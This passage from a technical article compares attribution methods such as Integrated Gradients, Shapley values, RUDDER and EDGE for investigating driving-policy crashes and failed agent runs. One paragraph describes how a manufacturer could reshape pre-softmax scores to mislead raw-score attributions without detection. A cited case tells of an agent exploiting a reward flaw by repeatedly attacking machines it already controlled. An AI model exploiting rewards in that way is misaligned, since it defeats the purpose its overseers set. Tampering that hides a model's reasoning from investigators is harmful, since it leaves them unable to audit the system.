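| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | m + 1 forward, m backward for m points |

Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the value of the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe it in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* as IG with a zero baseline and slopes measured at a single point, the observation itself. The braking score is flat at that point, so the result is zero.

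SmoothGrad makes many copies of the observation, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients. A copy has a slope above zero only if the noise pushes r + c below 1. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each signal, this happens in about 8 percent of copies. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it practically never happens. The size of the shares therefore depends mainly on the standard deviation, which the investigator chooses.

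Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network, dividing each unit's amount among the units that fed it in proportion to their contributions. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that a common version of LRP is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks. In the braking network, this version assigns the whole output to the constant 1 in 1 − ReLU(1 − r − c) and nothing to the signals. Other versions ignore such constants when dividing. If the network computed the score as ReLU(r + c) − ReLU(r + c − 1), they would give each signal 0.5, but with the original form they would have to divide zero by zero.

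DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) compares every unit's value with its value at a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. It handles saturation in a single backward pass. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), DeepLIFT usually approximates IG well but fails in recurrent networks that multiply internal signals together. Policies with an internal state often use such networks.

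LRP and DeepLIFT also violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), IG attributes 1.5 and −0.5 to the two inputs in both networks. DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 and −0.5 in one network but 2 and −1 in the other. Sarpong and Commey's survey lists the standard versions of LRP and DeepLIFT as invariant, which this counterexample contradicts. The difference could matter if a manufacturer restructures a network to run faster on the car's computer and gives investigators the original version.

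Occlusion replaces one input at a time with a reference value and records how much the output drops. Here the drop is zero for each signal, because the other signal alone keeps the score at 1.

Shapley values, which average over every order in which the signals can be added, give each signal 0.5 because whichever is added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing. This matches IG only because the two signals are equal. If the camera signal had been 0.5, IG would give the radar 0.67 and the camera 0.33, while Shapley values would give them 0.75 and 0.25. Sundararajan and colleagues note a wider gap when the score equals the smaller of two signals with values 1 and 3. IG then gives all the credit to the smaller signal, while Shapley values split it equally. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

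Computing exact Shapley values for 20 inputs takes about a million forward passes, so it is impractical for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 inputs. Investigators can instead randomly sample the orders in which inputs are added, but each sampled order still takes about 10,000 passes for such an image. For a policy with only a few sensor readings, they can compute exact Shapley values and use them to check the IG results.

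## Choosing the output to explain and the baseline to compare with

To use Integrated Gradients (IG), an investigator must choose the output F and the baseline x′. In the braking example, F was the score for braking and x′ was an observation without signals. Other choices can produce very different shares for the same policy and recording, so readers need to know F and x′ to interpret an attribution.

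### Scores, probabilities and differences

Suppose a policy on the mountain road receives three signals: an obstacle ahead (o), an oncoming van (v) and glare from the sun (g). Each is 1 if present and 0 if not. The policy computes these scores:

- braking: 2o + 3g
- keeping speed: 1 + 3g
- swerving: 2o − 2v + 3g

With all three signals present, the scores are 5, 4 and 3. Without glare, they would be 2, 1 and 0. Softmax ignores any amount common to all the scores, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in both cases, and glare has no effect on the vehicle's action. From a baseline with all three signals at 0, IG gives these shares:

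| Output | Obstacle | Van | Glare | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for braking | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Probability of braking | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Braking score − keeping-speed score | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Braking score − swerving score | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The attribution for the raw score gives glare the largest share. The arithmetic is correct, because glare raised the braking score by 3, but an investigator would be wrong to blame the glare.

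Real networks can contain such a common amount, because the training objective usually depends only on a softmax policy's probabilities. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every score can reshape the scores' slopes at will without changing the softmax output. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier altered in this way. Heatmaps computed from its raw scores tended to look the same whichever class the network assigned, but the alteration did not change heatmaps computed from its probabilities. A manufacturer could in principle alter a driving policy this way before handing it over, and comparing replayed probabilities with logged ones would not reveal it.

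*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) concludes that IG has to use probabilities. Otherwise, two networks that always give the same probabilities could receive different attributions. Many researchers still use raw scores. Sarpong and Commey, for example, define them as the output to explain whenever a network chooses among several classes.

People usually prefer raw scores because probabilities saturate. When an action's score changes slightly, its probability p changes by p(1 − p) times as much, which is about a thousandth when p is 0.999. This matters less for IG than for a plain gradient. The small factor can even help, because it damps leftover slopes on the flat part of the path, as *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests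 a variant of IG on three image datasets with three classifiers. Raw scores did worse than probabilities on a measure of attribution quality in all nine combinations.

A probability has a drawback of its own, which is that it compares the action with all the alternatives at once:

slope of p(braking) = p(braking) × Σ p(other) × (slope of braking score − slope of other score)

The sum runs over the other actions and gives more weight to the more likely ones. In the example, the obstacle gets 0.33 for distinguishing braking from keeping speed, the most likely alternative, while the van gets only 0.12 for distinguishing braking from swerving. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports this reading for image networks, where explanations that start from the softmax output show why the network preferred one class to the others.

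An investigator who wants to know why the car braked rather than swerved should explain the difference between those two scores. Subtracting cancels any amount common to both scores, and the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For braking and keeping speed, the difference is 5 − 4 = 1, or about ln(0.67/0.24). Unlike a probability, which flattens out near 1, the difference can keep growing. Each input's IG share of the difference is its share of one score minus its share of the other, so two attributions from the same baseline are enough.

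The investigator must still choose the alternative, which after a crash would often be the action that could have prevented it. If the policy gave that action a probability of one in a billion, the shares describe a choice that was not close, so the report should also state both actions' probabilities.

Some networks have a single output for two actions, such as braking or not braking, and convert it directly into a probability. Their raw score is already the difference between the two actions' scores, as *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) notes for classifiers. In Q-learning, the amount common to all the action values reflects how good the situation is whatever the policy does. An attribution for the value of braking therefore mixes the reasons for expecting a good or bad future with the reasons for braking. Subtracting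 another action's value leaves only the reasons for choosing braking over that action.

### Continuous commands

A steering policy may output an angle instead of scores. Many such policies draw the angle from a bell curve whose centre the network computes. The probability of any exact angle is then zero, so Beechey and colleagues explain the centre, which is the expected command. If the policy steers 12 degrees left and would steer 2 degrees right at the baseline, the shares add up to 14 degrees. This works if the curve's width is fixed. If the network also sets the width, an extreme angle may result from an unusually wide curve, which an attribution for the centre would miss.

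Treating numbered actions as continuous commands does not work. Some studies used SHAP, a software package that approximates Shapley values by averaging the output over inputs it treats as unknown, to explain the number of the chosen action. Beechey and colleagues object that this average may not match any valid action. It may also match the wrong one. If braking is 0, keeping speed is 1 and swerving is 2, an even mixture of braking and swerving averages to 1, the number for keeping speed.

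An exact command can also contain detail that doesn't matter. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that can avoid an oncoming vehicle by moving left by 0.12 or 0.15 and earns the same reward either way. An explanation of the exact number may highlight signals that account only for the 0.03 difference. Yang, Wang and colleagues therefore train a second network to mask parts of the observation so that the policy still earns the same reward. They tested the method on Atari games and in Duckietown, a driving simulator.

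This is risky after an accident because the reward may be flawed. If the designers set no penalty for passing close to cyclists, a mask that preserves the reward could hide the cyclist. The last 0.03 may also have been the difference between a near miss and a collision.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Investigators can also attribute the output of the value function, as researchers did for failures in the game CoinRun. The attributions then explain the agent's prediction of future reward, not its action or the reward it goes on to collect. Beechey and colleagues call these three quantities prediction, behaviour and outcome, and their framework, SVERL, uses Shapley values to attribute each of them.

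Their example of two cars at a road sign shows how much the results can differ. The first car uses only the direction on the sign, while the second can use either the direction or the distance. Both turns at that junction lead to the destination. At a second junction, the sign reads "left, 2 miles", and turning right takes the car off the map and ends the trip. A car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving.

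From the first junction, both cars collect 8 points whichever way they turn, so every share in the outcome is 0. At the second junction, a left turn yields 9 points and a right turn yields −1. If the first car has to choose by coin toss there, it averages 4 points, so the direction gets a share of 5 in the outcome and the distance gets 0. For the second car, the direction and the distance each get 2.5.

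SVERL explains the prediction by considering how well someone could forecast the points from part of the sign. Without any of the sign, the best forecast is 8.5, midway between 8 and 9. The direction or the distance alone reveals which junction the car has reached, so each gets −0.25 at the first junction and 0.25 at the second, even for the car that ignores distances.

Shares in the outcome and shares in the prediction differ even more in a game of noughts and crosses. Suppose the agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the correct value estimate is 0 in every position. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block the third square. Those two marks get the largest shares in the outcome, because an agent that didn't know about them might lose. But every square's share in the prediction is 0, so an investigator who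 looked only at the value function would conclude that no square mattered.

Several earlier studies applied SHAP to the value function and others to the policy, but Beechey and colleagues argue that none explained outcomes. Their argument is sound because the critic does not choose the actions. Hiding the opponent's marks from the critic changes the forecast, but the actor still receives them and still blocks. Explaining an outcome requires hiding an input from the actor and observing what happens next. The same objection applies to IG on a value output.

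Explaining outcomes properly takes a lot of computation. For every subset of the inputs, SVERL measures the average reward when the agent acts on that subset alone whenever it is in the situation under study, and on full information everywhere else. The largest example in the paper is Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 board, which has 16 inputs and therefore 65,536 subsets. The paper outlines a sampling method for larger problems but does not test it. For a vehicle, each subset would need many continued replays, and a camera image has thousands of inputs.

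### Attributing reward to parts of a network

*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains outcomes with less computation, using a method called Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG). The paper applies IPG to language models that solve mathematics problems. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is an action and each solution is an episode. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Plain IG cannot divide this reward among the parts of the network, because there is no gradient from the marking of the answer back to the network.

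Reinforcement learning faces the same obstacle during training, and IPG borrows its solution. The model writes several solutions to a problem. Each receives an advantage A, which is positive if its reward was above the group's average and negative if it was below. The slope for an internal unit i is then

slope_i = average over solutions of Σ_t A × ∂ log π(a_t | s_t; h_t) / ∂h_{t,i}

Here a_t is the token written at timestep t, s_t is the text so far, and h_{t,i} is the activation of unit i (the number it outputs). The slope is positive if raising the activation makes the tokens of successful solutions more probable than those of failed ones. As in IG, the method sums these slopes along a path from a baseline of zero activation to the actual activation.

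Li and colleagues prove that the shares add up to the expected reward with the actual activations minus the expected reward with the baseline activations. In practice, the shares can match this total only loosely, because the published settings use groups of three or five solutions and ten points on the path, and the advantage calculation divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the scale.

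The method found internal features that the model relied on. Setting the top-ranked features to zero reduced the accuracy of a small mathematics model from 63.0 to 28.8 percent, while doing the same to random features reduced it only to 59.8 percent. On a test of general instructions, removing the top-ranked features did no more damage than removing random ones.

Li and colleagues also compared the highest-ranked 5 percent of neurons with those that mattered most when groups of neurons were set to zero. The overlap was about 30 percent for IPG, 9 percent for plain IG and 6 percent for a random choice. Plain IG was therefore little better than a random choice, and IPG still missed most of the neurons that mattered. The evidence from amplifying the selected neurons is weaker. Amplifying them raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 10 to 20 percent, but amplifying random neurons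 raised it to 16.7 percent, a difference of only one problem out of 30.

An investigator could try the same calculation on a driving policy by setting the reward to 1 if the car avoids a collision. This would need a simulator that can run the policy many times from the same moment. If every run ended in a crash, all the rewards would be equal, so all the advantages would be 0 and no part of the network would receive any credit. This may well happen if the analysis starts too late in the episode.

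### Baselines for an accident

For any of these outputs, the investigator also needs something to compare the observation with. In the case of the false radar echo (r) and the false camera detection (c), the braking score was min(1, r + c) and the observation was (1, 1). Three baselines give three divisions:

| Baseline (r, c) | Score at baseline | Radar share | Camera share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
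| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the baseline (0, 0.5), the points on the path are (α, 0.5 + 0.5α), so r + c equals 0.5 + 1.5α and reaches 1 at α = 1/3. Both slopes are 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so each averages 1/3 over the path. The radar signal changes by 1, so its share is 1/3, and the camera signal changes by 0.5, so its share is 1/6. With the baseline (0, 1), r + c is at least 1 along the whole path, so both shares are 0.

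All three results are correct. An investigator can use the baseline (0, 0) to ask why the car braked when it would not have braked on an empty road, and (0, 0.5) to ask what raised the score after the camera had reported a weak detection. The baseline (0, 1) shows that the radar added nothing to a full camera detection. Someone who reported only this last result might rule out the radar as a cause, although its echo alone would have made the car brake.

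Zero is a common baseline, but it does not always represent absence. A distance sensor reading of 0 metres means contact with an obstacle. If preprocessing subtracts an average of 15 metres, an input of 0 to the network means the obstacle is 15 metres away. In a camera image, zero usually means black, so black pixels match the baseline and always get a share of 0. Zhuo and Ge show this with an image of a Doberman, a largely black dog. With a black baseline, the attribution misses the black parts of the dog and highlights the white background instead. A saliency map could miss a black car in the same way.

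An average observation avoids some of these problems, but it may describe a situation that never occurs. If an obstacle is on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half, the average contains a faint obstacle on both sides. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives the same warning about models of physical systems. If the system never reaches the average state used as the baseline, the model's response to that state may be meaningless, because the model learned only from realistic states.

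The last normal frame before the accident is at least a real observation. It suits a sudden event, such as a false radar echo that appears between two timesteps, but it hides the influence of anything that was already present. On the mountain road, the bend was wet at both timestep 39 and timestep 40, so the wet surface would get almost no credit for the decision to keep speed. If the policy would have taken the same action with nearly the same score at both timesteps, there is also little change to divide among the inputs.

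With a matched frame from a safe run as the baseline, the explanation can again include the wet surface. The investigator looks for a recording of the policy slowing down for the same bend from the same speed. IG then divides the difference in output among everything that differs between the two frames, including shadows, clouds and a camera angle off by a few pixels. This makes matching harder for images than for a short list of sensor readings. With either kind of frame, a policy with memory also needs matching earlier frames or a matching internal state. Otherwise the baseline combines the observation from one run with the memory of another.

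Some investigators may prefer to average the shares over many baselines, such as a sample of the training observations. This makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but it also mixes the answers to different questions, because each baseline sets up a different comparison. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) analyses the case in which all the baselines lie on the straight line between the original baseline and the observation. The average is then equivalent to ordinary IG with more weight on slopes near the observation. In the braking example, drawing baselines evenly from the line between (0, 0) and (1, 1) reduces each share from 0.5 to 0.125, partly because half of those baselines already have the observation's score of 1 and so leave no difference to attribute. Reporting the shares for several named baselines separately is more informative, especially if the investigator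 chooses the baselines before calculating any shares.

### Observations the policy never met

Even when both ends of the path are real observations, the points between them may not be observations that could occur. The image halfway between a frame with a van and a frame without one shows a half-transparent van. In the braking example, if the detectors can output only 0 or 1, every point strictly between the ends is impossible. IG gets all its information from the slopes at the points between the ends.

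Suppose a second policy in the example computes its braking score as min(1, 2r + c) instead of min(1, r + c). Because the signals are only ever 0 or 1, the two scores are equal in all four possible cases, and the policies would act identically on every road. But on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the new score reaches 1 a third of the way along, so IG gives the radar 2/3 and the camera 1/3 instead of 1/2 each. Training on real observations cannot favour either policy, so the difference in attribution comes from behaviour that nobody has selected or tested. Exact Shapley values with the same baseline use only the four possible cases, so they give 1/2 each for both policies.

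Newer variants of IG replace the straight-line path, and *FRInGe* (2026) compares several of them. Blur IG starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it, while Guided IG adapts the order in which the inputs change. Manifold IG uses a second network, trained to generate images, to make the points on the path look more realistic. In the version that *FRInGe* tests, both ends of the path are that network's reconstructions, so the explanation concerns a close copy of the observation. This is a considerable drawback for an investigator who has taken care to recover the exact input.

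IG² (Zhuo and Ge) uses the network to build both the path and the baseline. To explain why a policy kept its speed, an investigator would choose a reference frame in which it braked. The method then changes the recorded observation in small steps, each chosen to bring the network's internal activations closer to those for the reference frame. The final altered observation becomes the baseline, and the steps in reverse order become the path. This concentrates the changes on inputs the network is sensitive to, and the method can pick out the black parts of the Doberman. However, the procedure does not require the altered images to be ones a camera could record. The baseline is also calculated, which makes it harder to explain to a court than a frame from an earlier trip.

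Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight path but change how each step's credit is divided. If the output changes by δ between two neighbouring points, input i receives δ × w_i, where

w_i = exp(g_i² / τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j² / τ)

Here g_i is the slope for input i, and τ is the temperature. A large τ spreads the credit almost evenly across the inputs, and a small τ concentrates it on the inputs with the steepest slopes. The flat half of the braking path contributes nothing, because δ is 0 there. The weights add up to 1 at every step, so the shares still add up to the total change in output.

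In tests on eleven image networks, the method was about as good as the best alternatives on measures that depend only on the ranking of pixels. But it located objects about 24 percent better than the next-best method, and its attributions were about 47 times more stable when the image changed slightly.

Stability alone is weak evidence, because giving every input the same share would be perfectly stable but useless to an investigator. The formula also gives credit to inputs that the network ignores. If the braking policy had a third input with a slope of 0 everywhere, at τ = 3, which Myana and colleagues found effective for several networks, the radar and camera would get 0.37 each and the ignored input would get 0.26. A smaller τ would nearly eliminate that share. Since the weights are never negative, an input that lowered the output during a step also gets positive credit if the output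 rose overall. These properties make the method risky for deciding whether a policy used a particular signal at all.

### Matching the baseline to the test

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measured how much a mismatched baseline matters in a network whose components could all be tested separately. The network models a fruit fly's visual system to estimate motion from video, and has 604 types of connection between its cell types. Dhawan replaced the signal through each connection type in turn and measured the change in the motion estimate, for ten trained versions of the network and two kinds of moving pattern. The replacement was zero, the connection's average signal on other videos, or its signal during the other pattern.

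Under all three replacements, IG ranked a random connection from the 20 with the largest measured effects above a random one from the other 584 more than 91 percent of the time. This held even when the IG baseline was zero and the test used a different replacement. However, only about 9 or 10 of IG's own top 20 were among those 20, because ranking a few percent of the other connections too high is enough to fill many of the top places.

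The sizes of the shares were much less robust. Dhawan compared the order of all 604 shares with the order of the measured effects, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| IG baseline | Replacement in the test | Ordinary pattern | Contrast-reversing pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Zero | Average signal | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Average signal | Average signal | 0.57 | 0.39 |
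| Zero | Signal from other pattern | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| Signal from other pattern | Signal from other pattern | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Dhawan concludes that effect sizes are meaningful only for the intervention the attribution was built to match. IG sometimes did poorly even when matched, as the 0.12 in the last row shows, though the network's response to that pattern was often too small to measure reliably. A simpler method that uses slopes at a single point did better than IG when matched to the average signal, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. This is probably because IG moves all the connections from their baselines together, while the test replaced them one at a time.

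The test concerned internal connections in a network that is not a reinforcement-learning policy. The mismatch can also arise for sensor inputs, because IG shares and replacement tests both depend on the substitute value. An investigator who plans to test an attribution by replacing the radar reading with one from a safe run should therefore use that same reading in the IG baseline.

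## Finding the decision that led to the accident

An attribution explains one output at one timestep, so the investigator has to choose which output and timestep to explain. On the mountain road, the last timestep before impact is timestep 59, when the policy was steering hard left and the van was a few metres away. An attribution for that timestep, though the obvious choice, could be correct and still explain nothing about the crash, because perhaps no action could have prevented it by then.

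### When the outcome is already fixed

A car travelling at 20 metres per second on a wet road, where it can slow by 4 metres per second every second, needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed, it covers that distance in 2.5 seconds, or five timesteps of half a second. Braking that starts in the last five timesteps before the car reaches a stationary obstacle therefore comes too late to prevent the impact.

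The last moment at which a collision can be avoided also depends on the assumed driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, generated simulated collisions and checked whether a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. They used three published models of such a driver, which differ mainly in reaction delay and braking. The models avoided 88.7, 79.7 and 97.1 percent of the collisions, and only 2.2 percent were avoided by none of them. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary crashes, because the generator was trained to produce avoidable ones. But an investigator could start the same driver models from successively later timesteps of a real recording and note the first timestep from which each one crashes.

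The decision that matters comes before that point. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a paper on teams of language-model agents, defines the decisive step of a failed run as

t* = the earliest t at which replacing the action with the ideal one, and simulating everything afterwards again, turns failure into success

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also looks for the earliest such step, but it assumes that the rest of the run unfolds correctly after the replacement, which can change the answer. If the car had braked at timestep 40 and the same policy had then taken the next bend too fast, braking would count as decisive in *TRAJDEBUG* but not in *Who Broke the System?*. Both definitions require the replacement to correct a mistake. Without that condition, the search would go back to the start of the trip, because not setting off would also have prevented the collision with the van.

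In long tasks, the decisive step can come early. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines 47 failed runs of agents that edit software. The median decisive step came 28 percent of the way through the run, and the point of no return followed a median of six steps later. The decisive steps looked ordinary. Only 6 percent were edits, and 81 percent were reads, compared with 75 percent of all steps. Judges who labelled the same runs chose edits as the decisive step 31 percent of the time, probably because edits are where the mistake becomes visible.

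These positions are approximate. In the paper's repeat analysis of ten runs with a larger budget of steps, the decisive step stayed within three steps of the original in only six. In 30 of the 47 runs, the prospects worsened gradually rather than all at once, so picking a single decision is partly a matter of convention.

### Falls in value and unusual advantages

If the policy was trained with a critic, the cheapest search is to plot the value estimate over the episode and look for a sudden fall. A fall can be misleading if the policy was collecting rewards at the time, because rewards already collected no longer count towards the future. The advantage corrects for this. For a single timestep it is

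advantage_t = r_t + γ × V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward, γ is the discount factor and V is the value estimate. Suppose the car earns 0.3 for each timestep of progress, γ is 0.95 and the value on a clear road is 6. An uneventful timestep has an advantage of 0.3 + 0.95 × 6 − 6 = 0. If the value drops to 3 after timestep 40, the advantage there is 0.3 + 0.95 × 3 − 6 = −2.85. An investigator can compute the advantage for every timestep and inspect the timesteps where it is most negative. Researchers used unusual advantages in a similar way to find errors in CoinRun.

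A strongly negative advantage does not prove that the action was bad. If Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after taking action a in situation s, the advantage splits into two parts:

advantage_t = [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)] + [r_t + γ × V(s_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

The first bracket measures the choice of action and the second measures luck. If keeping speed had a Q of 5.8, the choice accounts for −0.2 of the −2.85. The remaining −2.65 comes from something the action did not determine, such as another driver crossing the centre line.

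The filter can also miss a bad habit, because a correct value estimate already accounts for how the policy tends to act. If the policy always keeps its speed in wet bends, V(s) equals Q(s, keeping speed), the first bracket is zero, and the value may have been low long before the bend. To detect such a habit, the investigator has to compare the Q of the chosen action with the Q of the best alternative. Many actor-critic programs don't estimate Q, and for those the comparison requires continued replay.

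The critic's value estimate may also fall late. If the critic never learned to predict lower returns on wet surfaces, its estimate will fall only when the car starts to slide, perhaps ten timesteps after the decision.

### Spreading the final return over the episode

Another approach is to train a separate network to predict a whole episode's return, or total reward, from its states and actions, and then divide the prediction among the timesteps. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method to speed up training when the reward arrives only at the end of an episode. The network is an LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory cells can store information over many timesteps. Each timestep's share of the prediction becomes its new, immediate reward.

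IG is one of three ways they propose to calculate the shares. The output F is the predicted return, and the inputs are everything the network received from the first timestep to the last. The share of a timestep is the sum of the IG shares of its inputs:

share_t = Σ IG_i, over all inputs i that belong to timestep t

By completeness, the shares of all timesteps add up to the predicted return minus the prediction for the baseline episode. The other two options are layer-wise relevance propagation and the difference between successive predictions:

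share_t = F(timesteps 0 to t) − F(timesteps 0 to t − 1)

These differences also add up to the overall change in the prediction, because the intermediate predictions cancel out. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer these differences and used them in their experiments, so RUDDER's results are not evidence for IG. They object to IG and relevance propagation because both use information from later in the episode to determine an earlier timestep's share, which can make the shares vary a lot between episodes.

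Hindsight is acceptable in an investigation, but it creates a problem that the paper calls explaining away. Let k be 1 if the car kept its speed into the wet bend, and let g be 1 if a guardrail later filled the image. Suppose k and g were equal in every training episode, and the return was −10 if both were 1 and 0 otherwise. Then three networks that compute −10g, −10k and −5k − 5g all predict the return perfectly. With a baseline of zero, IG assigns the whole loss to the guardrail in the first network, to the decision in the second, and half to each in the third. The training data gives no reason to prefer any of these networks, so IG could direct the investigator to the guardrail at timestep 55 instead of the decision at timestep 40.

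Successive differences reduce this risk if the network has to forecast the return at every timestep. Training enforces this by penalising errors in every intermediate forecast as well as the final one, as *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes. At timestep 40 the image does not yet show a guardrail, so a good forecast has to use the decision. RUDDER also gives the network the changes between consecutive timesteps instead of full states, which makes it harder to infer the outcome from a late state. For Atari games, however, the input also included the current frame, which may have brought back some of the problem.

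The LSTM should produce fewer false alarms than a critic without memory. The memoryless critic forecasts separately at each timestep, and its errors can look like sudden falls. Successive LSTM forecasts share stored information, so their errors tend to cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the other.

The shares describe the network that predicts returns, not the policy that drove the car. To apply IG to this network, an LSTM, Arjona-Medina and colleagues fix its forget and output gates at 1, because these gates can change the effect of an input long after it arrived. An investigator would have to train the network on many episodes, including enough crashes for it to learn from.

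### Learned importance and default actions

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a model built to show which timesteps matter. It needs only recorded states, actions and final rewards, and no access to the policy or the critic. A recurrent network summarises each timestep, and a Gaussian process (a statistical model of how similar cases vary together) links similar timesteps and similar episodes. The model then predicts the final reward with a weighted sum, and the weights serve as importance scores for the timesteps.

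To test the method, Guo and colleagues explained 2,000 games that an agent had won and found the 30 timesteps that were most often important. They then forced the agent to act at random at those timesteps in 500 new games. The agent's win rate changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Game | EDGE | Gradient-based methods | RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −65.5 | −30.3 | −19.9 |
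| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.1 | −29.3 | −32.5 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −43.5 | −37.9 | −21.8 |

The gradient-based methods, including IG, explained a recurrent network that predicted the final reward. EDGE did best in all three games, though its lead over RUDDER in You-Shall-Not-Pass was smaller than the variation between repeated experiments.

This test shows where random actions can ruin a good game. An accident investigator wants to know where a better action could have prevented the accident, and the evidence on that is weaker. Guo and colleagues also replayed lost games with random actions at the important timesteps, stored the actions that led to a win, and let the agent reuse them. Its win rate rose by only 1.2 to 2.9 points. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few timesteps, when the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues explain that the agent was out of position. If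 so, the mistake probably happened before those timesteps.

EDGE's basic weights are also the same for every episode, so timestep 40 has the same importance in every drive. Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *AIRS*, replaced them with weights that a neural network computes separately for each episode:

predicted reward = Σ_t θ(x_t) × g(x_t) + b

Here x_t summarises the episode up to timestep t, g and θ are neural networks, b is a constant, and the size of θ(x_t) is the importance of the timestep. Yu and colleagues tested the method on a driving simulator and three computer-security tasks. They replaced the actions at the selected timesteps with random ones and compared the change in reward with the change from doing the same at timesteps chosen at random. AIRS beat IG and two methods based on value functions in every task. They argue that value functions do poorly because they estimate the average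 of many possible futures, not the result of one episode. IG was also among the least stable methods when they repeated the training with different random seeds, especially on long episodes.

Their measure counts improvements and deteriorations alike, so a high score does not mean that the method finds mistakes. One of their cases is closer to an accident investigation. A program had failed to take over a simulated computer network, and AIRS picked out a timestep in the middle of the run. Yu and colleagues replaced the action at that timestep with a random one and let the program continue, and it took over the whole network. In the original run, it had kept attacking computers it already controlled because a flaw in the reward function rewarded such attacks.

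*Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) adapts a technique for locating faults in software. The user chooses a default action, such as continuing in the same direction. In each of many test runs, the agent takes the default action whenever it reaches one of a chosen set of states. The method then ranks the states by how much the policy's decisions there contribute to success, so a state ranks low if the default action would have done just as well.

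This default would fail on the mountain road. The policy kept its speed at timestep 40, so replacing its action with "continue as before" would change nothing, and the decisive timestep would rank as unimportant. Braking would be a better default for this crash. The default can also be a complete second policy, such as a cautious driving program.

### Attribution through frames and memory

The signal behind a decision may have arrived before the timestep at which the policy made it. If a policy receives the last four frames at once, IG treats every pixel of every frame as a separate input. Adding up the attributions within each frame shows how much that frame contributed to the output, but only for those four timesteps.

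A recurrent policy can use much older signals. The simplest option is to treat its internal state as one more input, which gives a share for memory as a whole but doesn't show what was in it. To find out, the investigator can unroll the network, which means treating all observations since the last reset as inputs and following the gradients back through every update of the memory. Suppose the memory follows the rule

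m_t = 0.9 × m_{t−1} + o_t

where o_t is 1 if a sensor detects a wet road and 0 otherwise, and the score for braking equals m_t. With a baseline of zero, a detection at timestep 40 has a share of 1 in the score at timestep 40 and of 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, at timestep 55. A small share is correct here, because the policy had largely forgotten the wet road. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that ordinary recurrent networks generally give recent inputs more credit than old ones.

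Unrolling follows only the route through the policy's memory. The decision at timestep 40 also affected timestep 55 through the road, because it made the car slide towards the guardrail. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, include this route by learning a model of how each state and action affects the next. They chain copies of the model together, one per timestep, change an earlier quantity by a small amount δ, and let the change spread forward to the present action:

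importance = |new action − original action| / δ

In one example, a car chooses its acceleration from its distance to an obstacle. An ordinary saliency method gives no importance to the distance already travelled, since the policy does not use it. The causal method gives the two distances equal importance, because travelling further brings the obstacle closer. In simplified blackjack, the player's earlier actions mattered more the closer they were to the final action.

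The investigator has to know in advance which quantities can affect which others, or infer this from data. Wang and colleagues also warn that their models may not work on images. If the actions are discrete, a small change may not alter the action, so the researchers measure the change in Q instead.

### Replacing an action and letting the agent continue

All these methods produce candidates, and continued replay can test them. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, published in October 2026, tested diagnoses in this way. Their agents were language models doing office work for a simulated online retailer, such as paying compensation for late deliveries. The procedure has six steps:

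1. Record a run that fails an automatic check of the final result.
2. Give the full record to another language model, which names one step and one replacement action. It knows that the run failed but not why.
3. Restore the environment by repeating the recorded actions up to that step, and confirm that every observation matches the record exactly.
4. Execute the replacement action and let the same agent continue on its own. Do this five times.
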